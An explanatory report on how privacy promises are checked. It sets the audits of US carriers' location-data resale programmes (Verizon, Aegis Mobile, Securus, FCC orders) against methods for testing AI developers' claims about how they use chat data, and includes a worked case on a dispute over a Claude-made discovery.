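# Privacy policies and actual data flows: what audits of mobile carriers show about checking AI developers' data-use claims

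## What carriers and AI developers promise about data, and what an audit is

A privacy policy is a company's public notice of what personal data it gathers and how it uses that data. The United States has no general federal consumer privacy law, and *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that these notices therefore remain the main public record of companies' data practices. The company that writes the notice also runs the systems it describes, so outsiders need another way to check whether the description is true.

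Carriers, the companies that run or sell mobile phone service, promised to pass on a customer's location only with the customer's consent. Developers of AI chat services now make promises about conversation data, meaning what a user types or uploads, the replies, and the logs the developer keeps about both. To test either kind of promise, an auditor examines data flows. A data flow is one movement of data, and a full description states who sends the data, who receives it, what it is, whom it concerns and on what condition it moves. "The carrier sends a stranded driver's position to a towing company, provided the driver has agreed" includes all five details. "We may share information with partners" doesn't specify which partners, what information, whom it concerns or on what condition it is shared.

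Three federal bodies help check such promises. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates carriers, can demand answers and documents from them, and can fine them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can require businesses to tell consumers about their data practices and to do what they said. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress and publishes the standards that government auditors follow.

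### Why a carrier knows where a phone is

A mobile network is made up of cells, each the area covered by one base station. During a call, the network can identify the phone's cell because the radio link runs through that cell's base station. An idle phone is harder to locate, yet a call may come in for it at any moment. Without a record of its location, the network would have to send a signal in every cell to find it.

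Operators avoid this by grouping cells into tracking areas. *5G New Radio Evolution Meets Satellite Communications* (2019) explains that an idle phone monitors the cells around it and sends the network an update when it enters a cell outside the areas where it has registered. While it stays inside them, it sends only a periodic update, typically once every 24 hours according to *On Security Research Towards Future Mobile Network Generations* (2017). When a call arrives, the network broadcasts a short "paging" message containing the phone's temporary identity across the area. Every idle phone there receives the message, but only the phone with that identity responds, and its request for a dedicated channel shows the network which cell it is in.

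A tracking area locates a phone much less precisely than a single cell does. *Experimental Analysis of Subscribers' Privacy Exposure by LTE Paging* (2018) gives about 100 square kilometres as typical for a tracking area in a 4G network and about two for a cell. Some operators first page the phone's last known cell, perhaps with its neighbours, and page the whole area only if the phone doesn't answer. This saves many messages but works only if the network has stored the last cell. The size of tracking areas is also an engineering compromise. *Pretty Good Phone Privacy* (2020) notes that they confine paging to a small part of the network while sparing a moving phone from constantly reporting in. Emergency calls are different because the phone and the network both try to work out an accurate position.

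A carrier has at least a rough location for every phone that can receive a call, and the customer cannot refuse to give it and still have a working phone. US law takes account of this by including location in customer proprietary network information (CPNI), the customer data that carriers have a legal duty to protect. The statute covers data that the carrier holds "solely by virtue of the carrier-customer relationship". The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), which imposed a money penalty on Verizon, sets out the rule that has been in force since 2007. With limited exceptions, a carrier needs the customer's express, opt-in consent before it discloses CPNI to anyone else. The reasoning behind the rule was that once another company has the data, the carrier no longer controls it and cannot get it back by cancelling that company's contract.

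Other businesses had uses for this by-product. A roadside assistance firm wants to find the broken-down car, and a bank may want to know whether a customer's phone is near the transaction it is checking. Verizon sold access to customers' locations to two aggregators, LocationSmart and Zumigo. They resold it, sometimes through another intermediary, to location service providers, the companies that wanted to find a phone. Counting the aggregators, 67 companies had access. Each provider had to apply with a description of its purpose, which the carriers called a "use case", and explain how it would ask customers for permission. A use case becomes an approved use once the carrier has cleared it.

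The provider usually asked for customers' consent. Verizon had contracts with the aggregators, which had contracts with the providers, but Verizon had no direct contracts with the providers. Its assurance that locations were shared only with consent was therefore mostly an assurance about how other companies behaved. Verizon ran the programme until March 2019, ten months after *The New York Times* reported on security breaches that involved one provider, Securus.

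### The path of a chat message

A chat message starts out differently because the user sends it on purpose. For example, someone might ask a chatbot about a rash and attach a photograph.

The user sees the question and the picture being sent, but the request also carries data that the user does not type. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the IP address, the browser type and settings, and the date and time of the request as log data. On the developer's servers, the model produces a reply, which the user also sees. It may produce intermediate working first, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) includes these "thinking steps" in the data that Google collects.

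The developer then stores the conversation. The entry in the user's chat history shows one copy of it. OpenAI says in its help page on consumer data that it stores content on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and around the world. The user has no list of these copies and no way to count them.

Afterward, or at the same time, developers run automated safety checks for content that breaks their rules, and a flag can change how long they keep a conversation. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps a flagged chat for up to two years and the chat's classifier scores for up to seven. Users probably won't notice these checks unless the developer blocks something.

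A person may then read the message about the rash. OpenAI lists four reasons its staff or contractors may do so: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user who has asked for support or fix a fault in the product, to handle a legal matter, and, if the user has not opted out, to improve the models. Google has reviewers read a subset of chats and keeps those chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. Users cannot see which of their chats are in the subset.

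Most promises concern the selection of data for training. At this step, users can see the training opt-out, a setting that tells the developer not to train models on their conversations. They cannot see whether the systems that assemble training data check that setting, or whether they check it for every copy of the data. If a user has allowed training, Anthropic may keep the data in de-identified form in its training pipelines for up to five years.

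The last promise concerns deletion. Anthropic says it removes a deleted chat from the user's history immediately and from back-end storage within 30 days, but users can see only the first removal. OpenAI also promises deletion within 30 days, except for data it keeps for legal or security reasons or has already separated from the account. Deleting data does not change a model that has already been trained on it. Anthropic acknowledges that turning off the training setting stops only future training, and that training runs already in progress will still use the data.

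The user has seen a switch, and has seen the message leave, the reply arrive, and an entry appear in the history and then disappear. These are weak evidence of how the developer uses data, because they all appear in an interface the developer built. An "off" switch shows only that the developer offers the choice and displays it correctly. A phone customer had even less evidence, because under Verizon's contracts the customer saw only the provider's request for consent, if the provider made it.

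### Four kinds of promise

Companies make promises about what data they collect, whom they share it with, how long they retain it, and what they use it for. OpenAI's policy has a separate heading for each. The distinction matters because a company can keep one promise and break another, and because users tend to assume that a promise about one covers all four. For instance, Google does not train on its "temporary" chats, but it stores them for 72 hours, and its reviewers may read them for safety purposes. A user who takes "not used for training" to mean "nobody keeps or reads this" has mistaken a promise about use for one about retention.

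There is a second division, between promises that something happens and promises that something never happens. Each kind of promise comes in both forms.

| Promise about | Something happens | Something never happens |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | OpenAI records the time and internet address of a request | OpenAI does not knowingly collect personal data from children under 13 |
| Sharing | Google disconnects chats from the account before sending them to service providers | OpenAI does not share ChatGPT conversations with advertisers |
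| Retention | Anthropic clears a deleted chat from back-end storage within 30 days | OpenAI keeps temporary chats out of the chat history |
| Use | Microsoft removes names and phone numbers before training, in the wording that King and colleagues report | Google does not train its models on temporary chats |

The claim "we obtain consent" means that before each disclosure of a customer's location, that customer consented to disclosure to that recipient for that purpose. Each consent should leave a consent record, a log entry stating that the customer agreed to a particular use. An auditor can match the list of disclosures against the list of consent records. If the lists are long, the auditor can check a sample, but a sample can easily miss rare failures. If one disclosure in a thousand lacked consent, a random sample of a hundred would contain no failures about nine times in ten.

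Matching also assumes that the records are true and that the list of disclosures is complete. The second assumption is itself a promise that something never happens, because it requires that no location ever left by a route the log does not cover. This is much of why "we obtain consent" is difficult to check.

An auditor cannot verify "We do not train on this" by looking up a log entry, because an event that did not occur leaves no record. The auditor has to identify every route by which a conversation could reach a training run and confirm that each is closed. A single chat found in a training set would disprove the promise. Searches that find nothing cannot prove it, and how strongly they support it depends on how likely they were to catch a violation.

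### What makes a check an audit

Companies use the word "audit" loosely, for anything from a consultant's visit to a court-ordered inspection. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, uses a stricter definition. Its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) define an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which someone gathers objective evidence and judges how far it meets a set of criteria. Auditing a promise about data requires specifying the criterion, the evidence, the auditor and the reader.

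An auditor compares what a company does against a requirement, called the criterion. The criterion can come from a law, a contract or the company's own policy, and the choice can decide the result. For example, a disclosure made with a forged consent record meets the criterion "every disclosure has a consent record" but fails "every customer whose location was disclosed had agreed". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or an organisation. A developer whose privacy policy promises very little could pass a verification of that policy and still do badly in an evaluation of its privacy practices.

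GAO's *Requirements*, the part of its auditing standards that deals with evidence, rate an auditor's own inspection above information obtained indirectly, original documents above copies, and a knowledgeable, unbiased third party above the management of the audited organisation. Testimony counts for more when the witness can speak freely. A larger quantity of evidence does not make up for poor quality. An auditor who relies on figures from the company's officials should also find out what those officials did to check them. For a chat service, a database query run by the auditor is better evidence than a spreadsheet prepared by the company's engineers, even if the numbers agree.

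As for the auditor, ISO distinguishes three positions:

- In a first-party audit a company checks itself. This includes the case where it hires an outsider to do the checking on its behalf.
- In a second-party audit a company, or someone acting for it, checks a supplier or another business partner in which it has an interest.
- In a third-party audit an independent auditing organisation or a government agency does the checking.

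Verizon hired a firm called Aegis Mobile to vet the companies that applied for location access and to compare their location requests with consent records. The FCC calls Aegis a "third-party Auditor", which is reasonable in everyday English because Aegis was a separate company. In ISO's terms, however, this was second-party work, because Aegis examined Verizon's business partners on Verizon's behalf. Even a thorough audit of this kind may not show whether the carrier kept its own promise to its customers.

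For these promises, an independent audit is a check by someone who neither works for the company nor depends on it for the evidence or the verdict. Even a third-party check guarantees little if the company picks the evidence. Few checks fully meet this definition. Company staff can see everything but have an interest in the answer. Outsiders may have no such interest, but Brundage and colleagues observe that they often lack the access they would need. They propose giving outside auditors deep access to non-public information under secure conditions, and grading each audit on a four-level scale by how much the auditor had to take the company's word. They wrote the proposal for safety and security claims, including the protection of user data from theft, but the grading could be applied to a claim about training with little change.

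ISO calls whoever requests an audit the audit client, which may be a regulator, a business customer or the company under audit. The people whose data is at stake are seldom the client, and they may never see the report. Brundage and colleagues would give the full text to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator, while outsiders could get a summary or a redacted version. Restricting the full report is reasonable because it can expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. But a customer told only that "an independent auditor reviewed our practices" doesn't know which practices the auditor reviewed, against which criterion, or on whose evidence.

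## Turning a privacy policy into claims that can be tested

An audit needs a criterion, but companies rarely publish one that is ready to use. A single sentence in a privacy policy can contain several promises and depend on a definition in another document. An auditor therefore has to rewrite the policy as a list of claims before testing anything. This is tedious but requires no access to the company's systems. An auditor who skips this step may test the wrong claim and find no problem, without learning whether the company kept the promise users relied on.

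### Collecting, dating and splitting

The auditor starts by gathering every document that binds the company or that a user would rely on: the privacy policy, the terms of service, the help pages, the text beside each setting, and the contracts with business customers. Anthropic's are well spread out. It has a privacy policy for registered users and a separate notice on model training, which also covers people who never signed up but whose details appear on web pages Anthropic collects. Its help pages list retention periods for chats. American schools have their own contract, the *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, which takes effect when the school first agrees to it online or first uses the service, whichever is earlier.

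Documents from the same company can give different retention rules. Anthropic's five-year limit on de-identified chats in its training pipelines comes from a help page. In its training notice, the company gives no number and says it keeps personal data "for as long as reasonably necessary", depending partly on how long the models trained on that data remain in service. The two rules may be compatible, since the notice also covers web pages and purchased datasets, but the auditor should record both and ask the company which one its engineers built into the deletion system.

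Each version also needs a date. In June 2024, Willison (2024), a software developer, quoted on his blog a statement in which Anthropic promised to train its models on what users submitted only with their "explicit permission". The company added that it had not used any such data so far. By December 2026, the training notice listed three ways a chat could enter training, only one of which was the user opting in. A person who used Claude in both years did so under two different promises. The list should include, as a separate claim, whether the newer rules apply to the older chats. Text beside a setting is especially easy to lose because companies can change it without keeping a public archive, so the auditor should take dated screenshots for each type of account and each country.

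Then comes the splitting. In its training notice, Anthropic includes among its sources of training data the user inputs and outputs "submitted as feedback, flagged for violating our Usage Policy", or covered by an opt-in. That one line breaks into four claims:

- A conversation that a user submits as feedback may enter training.
- A conversation that Anthropic flags as breaking its rules may enter training.
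- A conversation may enter training if the user has opted in.
- No other conversation enters training.

Only the last of these claims can turn out false. The other three are permissions, so a company that never trained on any feedback would not have broken them. But the last claim is also the only one Anthropic doesn't state, and readers have to infer it from the list. An auditor would do well to get it confirmed in writing before testing, because otherwise the company can respond to an unfavorable finding by pointing out that it never called the list complete. A user who left training off also can't conclude that nobody trained on their chats, because they could still have sent a chat as feedback or had one flagged.

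Finally, before looking at any evidence, the auditor writes next to each claim what would refute it. A single conversation in a training set would refute "no other conversation enters training" if its user had neither opted in nor sent it as feedback and Anthropic had not flagged it. If the auditor cannot think of anything that would refute a claim, the report should list that claim as untestable, so that readers can see how much of the policy consists of such claims.

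### The five parts of a flow

The five details in a full description of a data flow come from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed in the 2000s. One of the five is the condition on which information moves, which she calls the "transmission principle". She argued that people expect information about them to move, but only in ways that suit the setting in which they gave it. A patient who shows a doctor a rash expects the doctor to send the photograph to a dermatologist, but would be appalled if the doctor sent it to an advertiser. The sender, the subject and the photograph are the same in both cases, and only the recipient differs. A description that omits any of the five details can therefore cover both an acceptable flow and an unacceptable one.

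An auditor can use the theory as a form with five blanks: sender, subject, information, recipient and condition. Take the carriers' promise that they shared a customer's location only with consent. The sender is the carrier, the subject is the customer and the information is the phone's location, though the promise doesn't specify whether that means a cell or a street address, which are very different. The recipient is also missing, and filling it in shows that there were at least two flows, one from the carrier to an aggregator and another from the aggregator to a location service provider. The condition is consent, but the promise doesn't specify which of those flows the customer consents to, or for what purpose. Purpose has no blank of its own and usually fits best under the condition. For example, the towing company may have the location provided that it uses it to find the car.

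The blank for the subject, the person the data is about, is easy to fill in carelessly. If a user asks a chatbot about her mother's diagnosis, the user is the sender and her mother is the subject. The training setting records the user's choice, but her mother hasn't agreed to anything.

Nissenbaum also uses her theory to judge whether a flow is appropriate, but an auditor checking a promise doesn't need to. A company may describe all five parts of a flow, follow that description exactly, and still do something most of its users would object to if they read the description.

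### How a vague policy escapes contradiction

Once the claims are written down, the auditor can compare them with observed data flows. Researchers who study mobile apps have written software for this. PoliCheck, one of the better-known programs, extracts statements from an app's privacy policy about who receives which data and compares them with the app's network traffic. Such studies sort each observed flow into one of three classes. Suppose an app sends a phone's IP address to an analytics firm. The flow is clearly disclosed if the developer wrote that it sends IP addresses to that firm, and vaguely disclosed if the developer wrote only that it shares "device information" with "service providers". The flow is inconsistent with the policy if no statement covers it or if the developer denied it.

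*POLIGRAPH* (Cui, Trimananda and colleagues, 2022) refined the comparison by turning the whole policy into a graph. Its nodes are types of data and the entities that receive them. One kind of edge means that an entity collects a type of data, and can include its purposes for doing so. The other kind means that a broad term includes a narrower one. In the paper's example, the travel site KAYAK discloses "personal information" to "travel partners" and elsewhere counts location as personal information. The graph links travel partners to location, even though no sentence in the excerpt mentions both.

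The rule behind that inference is short. Write collect(n, d) for "entity n collects data type d", and subsume(a, b) for "a is the same as b or a broader term for it". Then:

collect(n, d) holds if the policy has a collection edge from some n′ to some d′ such that subsume(n′, n) and subsume(d′, d).

The rule is a sensible way to read policies, but it makes a company that writes less precisely less likely to be found contradicting its policy. Replacing n′ or d′ with a broader term can only add to the flows a statement covers. For example, a service with 20 possible kinds of recipient and 10 types of data has 200 possible pairs. The sentence "our payment processor receives your billing address" covers one pair, so an observer who saw any of the other 199 would have found an undisclosed flow. "Our partners may receive your information" can cover all 200, so no captured traffic would contradict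 it.

A company can also avoid contradicting its policy by defining terms narrowly. Cui and colleagues found that many companies describe data such as geolocation as "non-personal information", although common usage and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) would class it as personal. A company that does this can promise never to share personal information and still share locations. To catch this, the researchers compare each policy's own hierarchy of terms with an external one based on the CCPA. The external hierarchy also helps when a company leaves a term undefined, although the result then depends partly on the researchers' choice of definitions.

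Software can extract data-collection statements from privacy policies, but it still misses about three in ten. On a public collection of more than 6,000 policies, Cui and colleagues' tool found 70% of these statements, compared with 30% for an earlier tool, and more than 90% of what it extracted was correct. They also concluded that most of the contradictions reported by earlier work were false alarms. For example, a company can say that it collects data from users but not from children, or that it "shares" data but doesn't "sell" it, without contradicting itself. Layout is part of the difficulty, since 135 of the 200 policies that the researchers read through discussed the same types of data in different sections. With half a dozen AI developers to check, reading by hand seems the better choice.

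A more serious gap for this report is that the basic graph records the recipient, the data and the purpose, but not conditions such as consent. Suppose a carrier had written that it gives locations to a roadside assistance firm when the customer agrees. A location sent without agreement has the same recipient and type of data as one sent with it, so the comparison would class both as clearly disclosed. The carriers' actual failure was of this kind. A training opt-out raises the same problem, because the forbidden and permitted flows differ only in whether the user has opted out. For such promises, the auditor has to add the condition by hand and find separate evidence about it.

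A vague promise can still be useful. The auditor can label it as vague, ask the company to name the recipients and the data, and report the answer or the refusal.

### What reading and asking revealed about carriers

Government auditors read mobile companies' privacy policies this way well before the carriers' location programmes became a scandal. GAO's *Mobile Device Location Data* (2012) covered 14 companies: the four national carriers (AT&T, Sprint-Nextel, T-Mobile and Verizon), the makers of the main operating systems and phones, and the developers of popular apps. The auditors chose the carriers, operating systems and phone makers by market share. They read the privacy policies of 11 companies, leaving out three that only made phones, and put questions to all 14. Apple declined to answer but supplied documents.

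The criteria came from practices that industry associations and privacy groups had recommended. Under these practices, a company should explain why it collects and shares data, name the third parties that receive it, get consent, state how long it keeps the data and take responsibility for protecting it. GAO checked that the criteria broadly matched the Fair Information Practices, a set of privacy principles dating from 1973. The recommended practices were voluntary, so a company could fall short of all of them without breaking the law.

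Ten of the 11 policies disclosed that the company collected location data, but the policies were less clear about what happened to it afterwards. Four companies listed their uses of "personal information" without saying whether that included location, so a reader couldn't tell whether the list applied. T-Mobile classed location as personally identifiable and Apple classed it as non-personal, so the same sentence about personal information would have covered location data at T-Mobile but not at Apple. Most companies gave the types of third party that might receive locations, but some used vague terms such as "trusted businesses" or just "others". Seven policies included nothing about how long the company kept location data.

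Interviews supplied some of the missing details. The carriers gave retention periods from a few days to three years after a customer had left. Across the whole sample, three companies indicated they kept location data indefinitely. Officials at most companies said they kept it only as long as they needed it, which GAO pointed out could in some cases mean forever. Three carriers also said they used contracts to make third parties follow the industry's guidelines on location. Verizon's later assurance about consent also relied on contracts.

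In July 2022 the FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, asked 15 mobile providers similar questions about what location data they held, how long they kept it and with whom they shared it. She published their replies that August. AT&T reported keeping records of a phone's cell-site connections for up to five years, T-Mobile for up to two and Verizon for up to one. The three companies run the same kind of network and presumably have similar technical needs, so much of the difference looks chosen. On sharing, carriers described disclosures to law enforcement under legal process. Rosenworcel then asked the FCC's enforcement staff to investigate whether carriers were fully telling customers how they used and shared location data.

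Both exercises produced specific claims, which the policies alone had not, but those claims were the companies' own statements. GAO was an independent auditor, but for evidence of the companies' conduct it still relied on policies, interviews and written replies, which rank below direct inspection under its own standards. A carrier that passed customers' locations to others without consent could have answered every question in both reviews in good faith, if the staff who wrote the replies believed the contracts were being followed.

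### What AI developers wrote in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, King and colleagues did the equivalent analysis for AI, using the privacy policies relevant to the chatbots of six American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). They used qualitative coding, in which researchers read each text with a fixed set of questions and record the answers they find. They drew the questions mainly from the CCPA, which requires companies to disclose what personal information they collect and why. Using the same questions for all six makes them comparable and shows which questions a company has left unanswered.

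All six developers appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. They might also collect and train on uploaded files and sensitive details such as health and biometric information. Four of the six appeared to include children's chats in training, and four appeared to bring in customer data from their other products. King and colleagues also found that the policies often lacked essential information about the developers' practices. The word "appeared" matters because a policy that permits training on children's chats shows only that the company has kept that option, not that it has used it.

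By late 2026 OpenAI still trained on chats unless the user opted out, and Google had specified that it keeps chats read by its reviewers for three years. OpenAI's promise about under-13s is hard to refute because it includes the word "knowingly". An auditor who found a ten-year-old's chats on a server would also need evidence that the company had learned the child's age and carried on.

Anthropic's wording changed more. In 2024 it said it would train on users' chats only with their explicit permission, and its current notice adds feedback and flagged chats. The notice also describes users as having "opted into" training, whereas King and colleagues counted Anthropic among the six developers that appeared to train by default. Both descriptions can fit a sign-up screen where the training switch is already on and the user clicks past it. An auditor can easily test this by opening a new account,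 photographing the switch before touching it, and repeating the process for each country and sign-up method. Anthropic also reserves the right in the notice to reuse training material for newer versions of its models, so a choice made once can affect models that didn't exist at the time.

Business accounts usually come with the opposite default. In 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic promised business customers, in commercial terms separate from their consumer terms, that they would not train on those customers' content by default. An employee might paste the same document into a personal account and a company account under opposite rules, so a claim about "users" needs to state the account type in its condition. Contracts may also contain terms negotiated for one customer, which an outside auditor won't see unless that customer shares them.

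Training is also only one use of chat data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed studies of real-world Claude usage. Anthropic collected the data with its own analysis tool and gave the groups aggregate results. Such a study could draw on a chat that the company never trains on, without breaking any promise about training.

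### A worked case: the Copenhagen researchers and Claude

A dispute in September 2026 shows why it can matter to split a short denial into separate claims. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had found an unusual system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The system consists of a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, beside a long row of repeated DNA units. This pattern resembled the one that first drew biologists' attention to CRISPR, which is now used for gene editing.

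Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from *The New York Times*. The team had studied the enzymes for four years without publishing, and regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), a blog post that gathers the published statements.

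Mestre told *The New York Times* he was concerned that the information had been used to train later models. He also wondered whether Anthropic's own team had learned from his conversations, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which cites *MIT Technology Review*. He decided to stop using Claude, but he did not allege deliberate copying.

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system", using its own name for the discovery. It said Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that the company's molecular biology team had no access to such transcripts.

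The part about published work doesn't apply to the complaint, because the Copenhagen work was unpublished. The other two parts do, and each can mean several things.

| Claim | What would refute it | Evidence an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has never trained any Claude model on a user's conversation | One user conversation in any model's training data | Records of the sources of all training data, for every model |
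| Anthropic trained the model that ran the search on no user conversations | One user conversation in that model's training data | The complete list of datasets for that model, at every stage of training |
| That model's training data held none of the Copenhagen team's conversations | A matching passage | A search of the data for text that the team supplies |
| That data held nothing derived from the team's conversations | A summary, rating or artificial example based on them | Records of how Anthropic produced its internally generated data |
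| Nobody on the biology team had permission to open user conversations | One member's account with that permission | Membership lists and access rights for each date since the group began |
| Nobody on the biology team learned of the Copenhagen work from user conversations | A log entry, or a colleague's message passing the work on | Access logs, internal messages and interviews |

Taken literally, "any user transcripts" is the broadest claim, at the top of the table. That reading is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's training notice, which lists users' inputs and outputs among the sources the company may train on. The literal claim could still be true, because permission to use data doesn't prove that Anthropic used it. The statement more probably concerned a particular model or part of its training, but the quoted words don't identify which. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases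 with tandem repeat arrays*, the technical report on the finding, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues trace Claude's recognition of the repeats to signals inside a model called Mythos 5. An auditor would ask Anthropic to restate its denial, naming that model.

For Mestre, the claim about his own team's conversations matters most, and checking it might not take long. The auditor would ask the team which kind of account it used, what the training setting was on each date, and whether anyone had submitted a chat as feedback. Mestre said that his team had known of the repeats for more than a year, so the auditor would also ask when it first mentioned them to Claude. If Anthropic finished assembling the model's training data before that, the data could not have included the disclosure, and nobody would need to search it. If Anthropic finished later, the auditor would need a search of the data, and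 perhaps tests of the model for traces of the text.

The claim about access depends on who belongs to the "molecular biology team". In its announcement, Anthropic describes building a single team that works on everything from training Claude in biology to running laboratory experiments, so some members may handle training data. If that data includes conversations from users who opted in, a member could read them there without having permission to open the live chat system. An auditor who checked only permissions for the chat system would miss this route.

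None of this makes it likely that the Copenhagen work leaked. Similar findings can come from similar data, and Bot Mutiny quotes Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, as saying that "many of us know about these systems". Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. Yoon and colleagues report from the session transcripts that Claude noticed the repeats by examining the DNA directly. That is useful evidence about how the search went, but it comes from six Anthropic employees and doesn't show what the model had learned beforehand. It also doesn't show how far people guided the search, since Yoon and colleagues chose to examine reverse transcriptases. To check that, an auditor would need the initial prompt and the full session transcripts, but no users' conversations.

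## How the carriers' location programmes were audited and what the audits missed

In May 2018 the major American carriers all told KrebsOnSecurity (2018), the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs, that they would not share a customer's location with another company without that customer's consent, except in response to a court order or subpoena. They also pointed him to their privacy policies. By then AT&T, Sprint, T-Mobile and Verizon had each either run some kind of check on the companies that received locations or reserved the right to run one.

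The audit methods are public because the FCC investigated all four carriers, issued notices in February 2020 and confirmed them in final orders in April 2024. The FCC took most of its facts about the audits from the carriers' own written answers, so the orders are a fairly good guide to what the carriers checked but a weaker guide to how well they checked it.

### The resale chain

In a brief to a federal appeals court, Verizon (2024) described how its location programme was supposed to work when a customer's car broke down and the customer called AAA, a motoring association that used the programme. AAA would ask the driver for explicit consent, then send a location request and a record of that consent to an aggregator, either LocationSmart or Zumigo. The aggregator would pass the request to Verizon, which would ping the phone and use Verizon's cell sites to estimate the phone's position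 to within about 1,000 metres. The aggregators also dealt with other carriers, so AAA didn't need to know which carrier its member used.

Sometimes the data passed through an additional company. Verizon supplied locations to LocationSmart, which supplied them to a company called 3Cinteractive, which supplied them to Securus, a provider of telephone services for prisons. However many companies were involved, normally only the location service provider that received the data last asked the customer for consent.

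The aggregators had to hold the providers to this duty, and their contracts with AT&T and T-Mobile expressly required them to monitor the providers' practices. Nobody seems to have asked customers about the handover of their location data from carrier to aggregator. The FCC notes that neither AT&T nor T-Mobile claimed its customers had consented to it.

The carriers also differed in what they accepted as consent. T-Mobile accepted a reply to a text message or a click on a website, but it also accepted implied consent where a service "quite clearly relies on location data", such as roadside assistance. Implied consent is sensible for a stranded driver, but it leaves an auditor very little to inspect. Sprint required aggregators to get its written approval before using another intermediary, but according to the FCC, its contracts had no such requirement for the app developers who received the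 locations.

Counting the two aggregators, AT&T sold access to location data directly or indirectly to 88 companies, Sprint to 86 and T-Mobile to 75. The FCC listed 67 for Verizon but later accepted evidence that two had never taken part. The FCC's first count for T-Mobile was also wrong because it included eight companies twice. These were small errors, but an auditor can't test whether every recipient had consent without a correct list of recipients.

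### What Aegis checked

Verizon had the most elaborate audit of the four. Its outside auditor, Aegis Mobile, began work before a provider received any data. Aegis confirmed that the applicant was a real company, for example by checking that it had a federal tax number, and searched for criminal convictions and civil judgments. It also checked that the proposed use fell into one of the six categories Verizon allowed: call routing, roadside assistance, proximity marketing, transport and logistics, fraud and identity checks, and mobile gaming or lotteries. Verizon then did its own review and turned some applicants away.

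Once a provider was in the programme, Aegis compared consent records with access records every day to check whether each request had a matching consent. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture and Admonishment* (2020) describes what the records contained. A consent record had the phone number, the customer's action, a reference identifying the consent, and a time. An access record had the phone number, the consent reference attached to the request, and the request's date and time.

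At first, Aegis often failed to match location requests to consent records. Over five and a half months in 2017, its first attempt left more than half of one provider's transactions unmatched, though other providers did much better. Verizon and Aegis attributed such gaps to the volume of records, changes of company name and ownership, and trouble with file transfers. Aegis then went back to the aggregators or their customers, corrected misaligned data, and eventually matched 99.95% of requests. It individually checked a random sample of the rest and found a consent record for each request in the sample.

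The improvement from under 50% to nearly 100% could well be innocent, because matching records across two large databases is difficult. But the follow-up partly involved asking the companies under review for records they should already have supplied, and they could create a missing record as easily as find one. An auditor would want to know when each late record was created. The FCC also complained that neither Verizon nor Aegis explained why some providers had done so much worse than others. It regarded the first-attempt figures as a warning about the providers' record-keeping, while Verizon regarded them as preliminary results that the FCC had misread.

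Verizon and the FCC also disagree about where the records came from. Verizon told investigators that Aegis had compared the aggregators' records with those of Verizon's own location platform. But in a February 2020 declaration, Aegis's chief executive, John Bruner, described both sets as coming from the aggregators, and the FCC concluded that Aegis had only compared an aggregator's records with other records from the same aggregator. In a later brief, Verizon cited a second declaration by Bruner and maintained that Aegis had also checked transaction records against the platform.

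If Verizon is right on this point, its audit was better than the FCC thought, but only at checking whether an aggregator's list of disclosures was complete. Verizon's platform logged the requests it received, so comparing the list with that log could reveal requests the aggregator had left out. The platform had no independent record of whether a customer had consented, and both versions of the audit relied for that on records that originated with the provider.

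Aegis also looked for sudden increases in requests or in failed matches, reviewed each provider at least once a year, and sent "secret shoppers" to see how providers asked for permission. The shoppers could check whether a provider's approved service showed a proper consent message. But they posed as customers of that service, so a provider with a second, hidden service had no reason to show it to them.

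Verizon had a fairly specific warning about this in August 2017, when a caller alleged that a bail bonds company was getting customers' locations without consent. Verizon's investigators decided that the company was probably a rejected applicant that was receiving no location data, but they also concluded that companies in the programme could "falsify consent records" to obtain locations. According to the FCC, they recommended no further measures to prevent such fraud. Verizon later pointed out that the investigators had called it unlikely in the same report because of existing oversight, but that oversight relied mainly on the consent records they had said could be falsified.

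### Securus and the sheriff

Securus had permission to use locations only to check that the person receiving a prisoner's collect call wasn't close to the prison. The recipient was supposed to hear a recorded request for consent before the check.

Securus also ran a service that Verizon had never approved, in which police and prison officials could locate a phone without its owner's knowledge. The official entered a number, uploaded a document, and ticked a box certifying that the document gave permission for the search. The system returned the location immediately, and nobody at Securus read the document.

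Cory Hutcheson, a sheriff in Missouri, took advantage of this between 2014 and 2017. Federal prosecutors found that he had uploaded his health insurance policy, his car insurance policy and pages of training material for sheriffs. He also sent in defective search warrants, some unsigned, and in most of those cases notarised his own signature. He submitted thousands of requests and located hundreds of people. His apparent targets included the previous sheriff, a judge and at least five highway patrol officers. In November 2018 he pleaded guilty to charges arising from the searches.

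Securus's hidden service would have broken Verizon's promise even if every official had uploaded a valid warrant. Verizon had a separate procedure for police requests, outside the location programme. It released locations through Securus on the understanding that the customers had consented, and they hadn't. The FCC therefore treated every lookup through the hidden service as an unauthorised disclosure, and called Sheriff Hutcheson's fraudulent lookups "doubly unauthorized".

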